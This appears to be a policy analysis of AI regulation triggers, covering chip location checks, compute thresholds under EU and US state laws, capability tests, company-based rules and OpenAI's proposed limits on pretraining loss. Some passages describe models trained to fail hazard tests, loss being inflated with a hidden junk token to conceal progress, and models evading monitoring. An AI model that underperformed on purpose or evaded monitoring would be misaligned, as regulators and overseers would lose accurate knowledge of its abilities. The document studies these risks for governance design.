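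Location checks are the most promising new idea for export controls. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, so it can't be in mainland China. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and H100s already have secure hardware that could answer the challenges.

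These checks could have shown much sooner whether Megaspeed's missing processors had left Malaysia. They wouldn't reveal who was using a chip remotely, because a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is where its owner says it is. Enforcing the November rule therefore depends more on data centres checking who their customers are and who owns them. A customer can divide its work among several providers, so the providers would also have to share information.

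Cloud companies can already distinguish AI training from other work fairly well. Software identified it with 95% accuracy from measures such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested such software on customers trying to disguise what they are doing.

Meters and off-switches would give governments much more control, but they are much further from being ready. The H100 has counters that record how many operations it performs, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and an owner might be able to tamper with them. A secure version has to work even when the person holding the chip wants to defeat it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that it would be secure enough if breaking it cost more than complying or left evidence for inspectors. A state could take individual chips apart in a laboratory, but would struggle to do this to thousands.

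Remote off-switches also face political resistance because they would let the few countries that control chip production, above all the United States, disable other countries' data centres. Buyers would have a strong reason to look for chips without the switch, including Chinese ones. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip might reassure buyers, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

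Most mechanisms of this kind can't be added to chips already in use. Secure meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so they would not be common before about 2032. If better methods kept cutting the compute needed for training by two-thirds each year, a training run that takes 32,000 chips today would by then take fewer than a hundred.

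## What should a rule count: training compute, model performance or company size?

Chip controls limit the hardware a developer can get. Laws on frontier models mostly let developers train what they like, but impose duties such as testing and incident reporting once a model crosses a threshold. Legislators have to set that threshold before they know what the next model can do, and so far they have usually based it on training compute.

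### What the law counts now

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer then has to test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights. It can argue that the model is less capable than expected for that much compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its test results and how many businesses use it.

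*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that the European count includes everything a developer does before deployment to make the model more capable, such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. Including this work can decide whether the Act's extra duties apply. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule, 3% below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Rewriting 10 trillion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model would add about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP and bring the total just over the threshold. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept estimates within 30% of the true figure, so for a model this close to the threshold, the developer's counting method could determine whether the extra duties apply.

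The guidelines also make a company that modifies somebody else's model legally responsible for the new version if its own training used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a third is 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 1,000 H100s running for 90 days. According to Khatri and colleagues' figures, DeepSeek's RL run for R1-Zero used 3.75% of the base model's pretraining compute. An outside company could therefore download a base model, turn it into a strong reasoning model, and stay far below the limit.

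California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines compute, company size and capability. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and RL. It places the heaviest duties on developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

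The compute threshold in SB 53 may now be too high. Sam McCandlish says most Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. If he counts compute as the law does, most of those models are not "frontier models" under California law, although they are among the most capable in the world. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if even one of its models had exceeded the threshold, but the duties tied to particular models would not apply to those below it. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

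New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 figure. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. A $5 million minimum would miss most distillation. Eight H100s, rented at $3 an hour each, can train on 80 billion tokens of a rival's answers in about three months for roughly $50,000. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, including a $500 million revenue test.

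The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report their largest training runs to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and since then the main American rules based on compute have been state laws.

### What a compute count misses

The fullest account of the gaps is *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote in 2025 with contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Google DeepMind has an interest in criticising these rules because it has to comply with them, but most of the examples rest on public test results.

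One problem is that a simple total treats all FLOP as equal. OpenAI probably made o1 from GPT-4o with additional training that used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. At its highest reasoning setting, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, compared with GPT-4o's 48%. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%. Epoch AI estimates that spending the same compute on more pretraining would barely have changed the scores. Some of o1's gain also came from reasoning longer when answering, which doesn't count as training compute.

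Such proportions also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. From a starting share of 10%, a single tenfold increase makes RL as large as pretraining, which is roughly what xAI reportedly did for Grok 4. A compute total that includes RL would count a run of that size but would not measure what the model learned from it.

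Regulators' totals leave out much of the compute behind a model. A distilled model learns from answers produced by a teacher model, but regulators typically count only the compute used to train the student, not the compute used to train the teacher or produce its answers. Meta made the smaller Llama 4 models by distilling Behemoth, its largest. Synthetic data also takes compute. In an extreme case, generating training text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model. The EU counts that compute, but the Biden order did not. Neither rule neatly covers newer methods such as Moonshot's for Kimi K2, in which models wrote practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes.

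No legal count includes the compute used for reward models either. These are separate models that grade attempts during RL when no simple program can check the answer. A developer may generate and mark millions of responses to train one. OpenAI's researchers gave such models and a "universal verifier" much of the credit for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

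Even careful researchers disagree about how much compute a well-documented training run used. Epoch AI estimates that the RL stage of R1-Zero used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining, five times the share that Khatri and colleagues report. A company that wanted to stay under a compute limit could choose the method that gave the lower figure.

A model's performance also depends on what people do with it after release. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, adds software that lets the model read files, run programs and correct its own mistakes. In Epoch AI's comparison, o3 did significantly better with tools than without, although its training compute was the same in both cases.

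### Compute as a first filter

These objections don't defeat the most modest case for thresholds, which uses compute only to select models for testing. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defends this use because a developer can calculate compute before training starts, when a regulator can still ask for precautions. The calculation costs almost nothing, and outsiders can check it against chips and electricity bills. Large runs are also so expensive that universities and small companies rarely come near the threshold. Heim and Koessler would not use compute to decide which safeguards a model needs.

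*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives another reason to begin testing before anyone has seen a dangerous ability. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly add or subtract until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to marking answers simply right or wrong. But a jump measured that way still matters for cyberattacks, because a nearly correct exploit fails. Even without a compute threshold, a judge could treat a very large training run as evidence that the developer should have foreseen some harm.

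How low to set the filter depends on how much models trained with the same compute differ in efficiency. Suppose a dangerous ability appears at 10^26 FLOP in a model of typical efficiency. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in efficiency between the 10th and 90th percentiles of one developer's models. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that a model trained with a given amount of compute already has the ability is as follows.

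| Training compute (FLOP) | Chance that the model has the ability |
|---|---|
| 10^24 | Less than 0.1% |
| 10^25 | 6% |
| 3 × 10^25 | 20% |
| 10^26 | 50% |

A threshold set where the danger is expected would therefore miss many dangerous models just below it, while one set ten times lower would miss few. Mertens and colleagues found a 186-fold spread for hard mathematics, which would raise the chance at 10^25 FLOP to 13%. These percentages are rough because most of their models were small and many were fine-tuned versions of others.

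The safety margin also shrinks. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, a tenfold margin lasts about two years. If they cut it to a tenth each year, the rate Anson Ho thinks most likely, the margin lasts one year. A yearly review like California's is barely frequent enough, particularly if legislators take another year to act on it. Hooker's complaint that regulators had never justified their numbers applies here too, because somebody still has to judge at what level of compute the ability will appear.

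Epoch AI's position is fairly close to Heim and Koessler's. It expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the largest compute budgets, and it thinks compute could still identify which models deserve scrutiny. But it worries that compute becomes a worse filter as the counted part of training becomes a smaller share of the whole. The McCandlish disclosure suggests that this had happened by 2026 for at least one leading company.

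### Testing what the model can do

A legislature could instead attach duties to test results, for example by requiring stronger security for any model that can complete a simulated attack on a company network. Such a rule would cover distilled or unusually efficient models without anyone having to trace where the ability came from. SB 53 partly does this, though each large developer chooses its own tests and limits.

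A fixed test score goes out of date even faster than a fixed amount of compute. Understanding AI reports scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge that developers used to report with every release. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. A law that set its limit at 85% in 2022 would soon have applied to almost every new model, and a limit of 95% would never have applied to any.

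Short tests are also noisy. If a model solves half of all problems of a certain kind, its score on 30 of them will typically be off by about nine percentage points. Two runs of the same model could fall on different sides of a legal limit, and a developer could report the lower score.

Tying legal duties to test scores would also change developers' incentives. Companies now tune their models to score well on public tests because high scores attract customers. If a high score on a hacking test brought expensive duties, a company would gain from a low one. It could train the model to fail the test, or withhold the tools and time the model needed to pass. An outside tester would then have to fine-tune the model or try better prompts to find out what it could do, which takes skilled staff and deep access to the model.

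Tests of the most serious dangers are also slow, and no regulator could ask for a new laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues before every release. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. That is a serious weakness, since these abilities would let a model help build its successor.

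The basic limit of performance testing is that it can begin only once there is a model to test. By then the company has the weights, can use them internally and could lose them to a thief. A developer can reduce this problem by testing partly trained versions and stopping if one does surprisingly well. But somebody has to know in advance which training runs to test this way, so compute is still needed as a filter.

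### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose applying the most important rules to companies instead of models. The rules could cover companies whose annual spending on AI research and development passes a threshold. Many risks depend on how a company behaves across all its models, including how well it protects their weights and what it does with systems it has not released. A company-based rule would apply whether a capability came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, and nobody would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

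Such a rule would also cover models that a company uses internally but has not released, such as Anthropic's best one. SB 53 partly deals with these by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Revenue is an easy trigger to check, but it measures sales. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell could train a frontier model and stay below the $500 million revenue threshold, while a large retailer that pretrained one mediocre model would be above it. Research spending is closer to what the rule is meant to capture, but companies and their accountants would have to agree on what counts as AI research.

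Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, count a company's compute in a way that avoids both problems. They want to limit how much compute a company may use to make AI more capable, so they sort its uses of chips into those that count toward the limit and those that don't. A good definition has to slow progress when regulators tighten it, hold up against companies that relabel their work, and be simple enough for experts to agree on most cases. Counting everything the company does would meet all three conditions, but they leave some uses out so that companies can still put chips into safety research and serve outside customers.

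Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases as capabilities work and ignore activities that take little compute. Ignoring those activities is risky if a method takes almost no compute to discover. A quarter of the pretraining innovations that Barnett studied needed practically none. However, using such an idea at full scale does take compute, which the company would have to count.

The harder objection to company-based rules is that they miss small but capable developers. Distillation lets a company with modest spending approach the abilities of a rich one, and a developer fine-tuning an open-weight model may spend less than any plausible threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is best at covering the organisation that first reaches a new capability, because getting there first has so far taken a great deal of money. To cover models that others make cheaply, a government would also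 need a rule based on what the model can do.

### Counting inference

A rule could also apply when people use a model. Epoch AI's examples of tools and Ord's work on longer reasoning suggest that a training threshold misses a growing part of what a model can do. The European count ends at deployment, so it excludes this part.

The amount of inference compute is a poor indicator of whether anyone is doing harm. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that a single request takes very little compute, while all the requests to a popular service can together exceed the compute used to train the model by several orders of magnitude. A threshold based on the total would mostly reflect how popular a model was.

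Counting by customer has a similar weakness. In the AISI simulations, an attack could use up to 100 million tokens, or about 10^19 FLOP for a model with 50 billion active parameters. A software company with 1,000 programmers, whose agents each process 10 million tokens a day per programmer, would use 10^21 FLOP a day. That is a hundred times as much as the attack, so a regulator looking only at quantities would investigate the software company first.

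Inference rules therefore have to depend on who the customer is and what the model is doing. A cloud company could check the identity of anyone who rents a large number of chips, and a developer could reserve its most capable hacking tools for registered security firms, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do. These rules can be precise because the provider sees the requests. They stop working when someone downloads a model and runs it on their own hardware.

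### A limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed counting something closer to performance. When Pachocki published the company's loss record, he argued that developers should agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman took up the general idea a week later. They want companies to agree on how intelligent their systems may become and to have safeguards in place before each step up.

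Loss has an advantage over compute as a measure because it accounts for more efficient training. If a better method lets a developer reach the same loss with a third of the FLOP, the model counts as smaller under a compute threshold but not under a loss limit. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase considers perplexity much better than compute because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A regulator using a loss limit would not have to keep lowering its limit as pretraining algorithms improve.

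Some evidence also suggests that loss tracks ability better than model size does. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares models of different sizes trained on different amounts of text. Models with the same loss did equally well on a range of tasks, whatever their size, and some abilities appeared only once loss had fallen below a certain level. This held when the models shared the same type of text, tokenizer and network design, all of which differ between competing companies.

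A fairly simple solution to the tokenizer problem is to compare loss per character instead of loss per token. Suppose one model's tokens average four characters and its loss is 0.90 per token, while another's average five characters and its loss is 1.05. The second is the better predictor, because its loss per character is 0.21, compared with 0.225 for the first. Ivanov corrected for tokenizers when comparing open-weight models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a neutral third party could easily assemble a shared set of test text for all the companies.

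Deciding where to set the limit is harder. Pachocki himself lists as weaknesses that loss is far removed from any practical test of danger and that nobody knows how low it can go. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. So setting a limit on loss would take the same sort of judgement as setting a compute limit of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Larsen and colleagues worry less about this because they think companies should slow down now, whatever the exact figure. Readers who don't share that view have more reason to ask what a given loss means.

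### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's answer came on 4 December. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The main weakness of a limit on loss is that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) explains that a limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Larsen and colleagues, who otherwise support the proposal, find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build still more capable systems without breaking the limit.

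Kaplan also thinks a company could make its model's loss worse on purpose with almost no downside. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every word containing a Z, which makes its loss infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

A developer could hide a model's progress in a less obvious way, perhaps with little effort. It could train the model to put 5% of its probability, at every step, on a junk token that never occurs in real text. Software would remove the token before anyone saw an answer, so users would notice nothing. The probability of each real token would fall to 95% of its former value, which would raise loss by −ln(0.95), or 0.051. That is about four months of progress at OpenAI's rate since February 2026. Putting 14% on the junk token would hide the whole improvement from GPT-4 to the model that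 scored 0.76.

An auditor who could see the probabilities would spot this trick in minutes. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch the crude versions by reading the training code and datasets, and by training the model a little more to see whether its loss drops quickly. They are less confident about changes made for legitimate reasons that have the same effect, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once instead of one. A loss limit would therefore need inspectors with access to a company's most closely guarded files, and Pachocki's proposal doesn't name anyone to do the job.

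Kaplan's remaining worry is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards RL and the risks of flawed training environments. This might happen anyway, since developers were already increasing RL quickly without a limit, but a limit would remove the main alternative. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in avoiding the limit, because it has been improving its pretraining and would have to stop, though the same is true of OpenAI.

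Lorica also mentions that companies could spend the wait under such a limit finding better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, a stock of discovered but unused methods. A company could apply these methods all at once if the limit were lifted, or a thief could take them to a company that had never accepted the limit.

During a six-month freeze, better methods would raise effective compute by a factor of 1.7 if efficiency triples each year, or 3.2 if it grows tenfold. By the average Llama slope, this overhang is worth roughly two to four months of ordinary frontier progress. The freeze would therefore still delay progress by two to four months after companies had applied all the methods they had saved up, ignoring any chips they bought in the meantime. This supports Larsen and colleagues' view that the overhang makes a limit less useful but not harmful. They would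 prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well.

Ivanov's results suggest that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov points out that this slowdown may be better than nothing and could even be the right amount.

### Why loss and test scores have come apart

In 2026 OpenAI's loss curve bent, but the capability indexes from Epoch AI and METR did not. The dispute over RL would matter less if loss and capability moved together in practice.

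In a research note dated 5 December, three METR researchers suggested a reason, according to Techkoll. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Both indexes let a model write as much as is useful, so improvement in either ability raises the score. The balance between the two in OpenAI's models has changed over time. Before 2026, the models may have improved mainly by making better use of extra tokens, which leaves loss almost unchanged, and since then mainly through pretraining. The score would then rise steadily even as progress in each ability sped up or slowed down.

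METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its notes get less review than its full reports. The explanation also works only if one kind of progress slowed at about the time the other sped up. That would be a coincidence unless OpenAI moved staff and chips from the first to the second.

If METR is right, the steady indexes are not evidence against a real improvement in pretraining. But a limit on loss would restrain only one of the two sources of progress, and a company could shift its effort back to the other, as it may have done before. A capability index would measure the combined progress from both, but only after training, and a regulator couldn't rely on it for warning that one source had begun to accelerate.

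### Measuring several things at once

Kaplan wants to keep loss as a measure, but also to track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last comes closest to his stated aim of preventing AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. It is also the hardest to measure, and METR's estimates for Anthropic varied widely even with access to internal data.

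Such measures could support the legislation that Dario Amodei proposed in November. Under it, a company that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. The rule would need a definition of "much stronger". Training compute would be a poor basis because a large improvement can come from reinforcement learning or better methods. The definition would probably have to use tests of the finished model. Loss might give advance notice, since developers can forecast it before a run ends.

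The White House accord on superintelligence is less specific, at least as Altman describes it. Companies agreed to set standards and best practices for safety, and he suggested they might discuss perplexity as part of that work.

The table compares the options on four practical points.

| What the rule counts | Known before training | Covers post-training | Covers distilled models | Checkable by outsiders |
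|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, approximately | Only as additional FLOP | Usually only the student's own training | Partly, from chips, power use and records |
| Capability tests | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough access to the model |
| Company spending or revenue | Yes | Yes | Only if the company is large enough | Yes, from audited accounts |
| Inference compute | No | Partly | Yes, if a company hosts the model | By the host, but not on private hardware |
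| Pretraining loss | Forecast, with some error | No | Only the student's pretraining | Only with access to the base model |

Capability tests cover the most models but give the least warning. Spending and compute are the easiest to know in advance, so a regulator could use them to decide which companies must prepare for testing. It could set the compute threshold well below the level at which it expects trouble. The safeguards a model needs would then depend on its test results, whatever its training compute. The EU's system already allows much of this, because the Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. To use that power well, the Commission has to learn of such a model soon after it is trained, but a cheap model from a small company may be public before any regulator has tested it.
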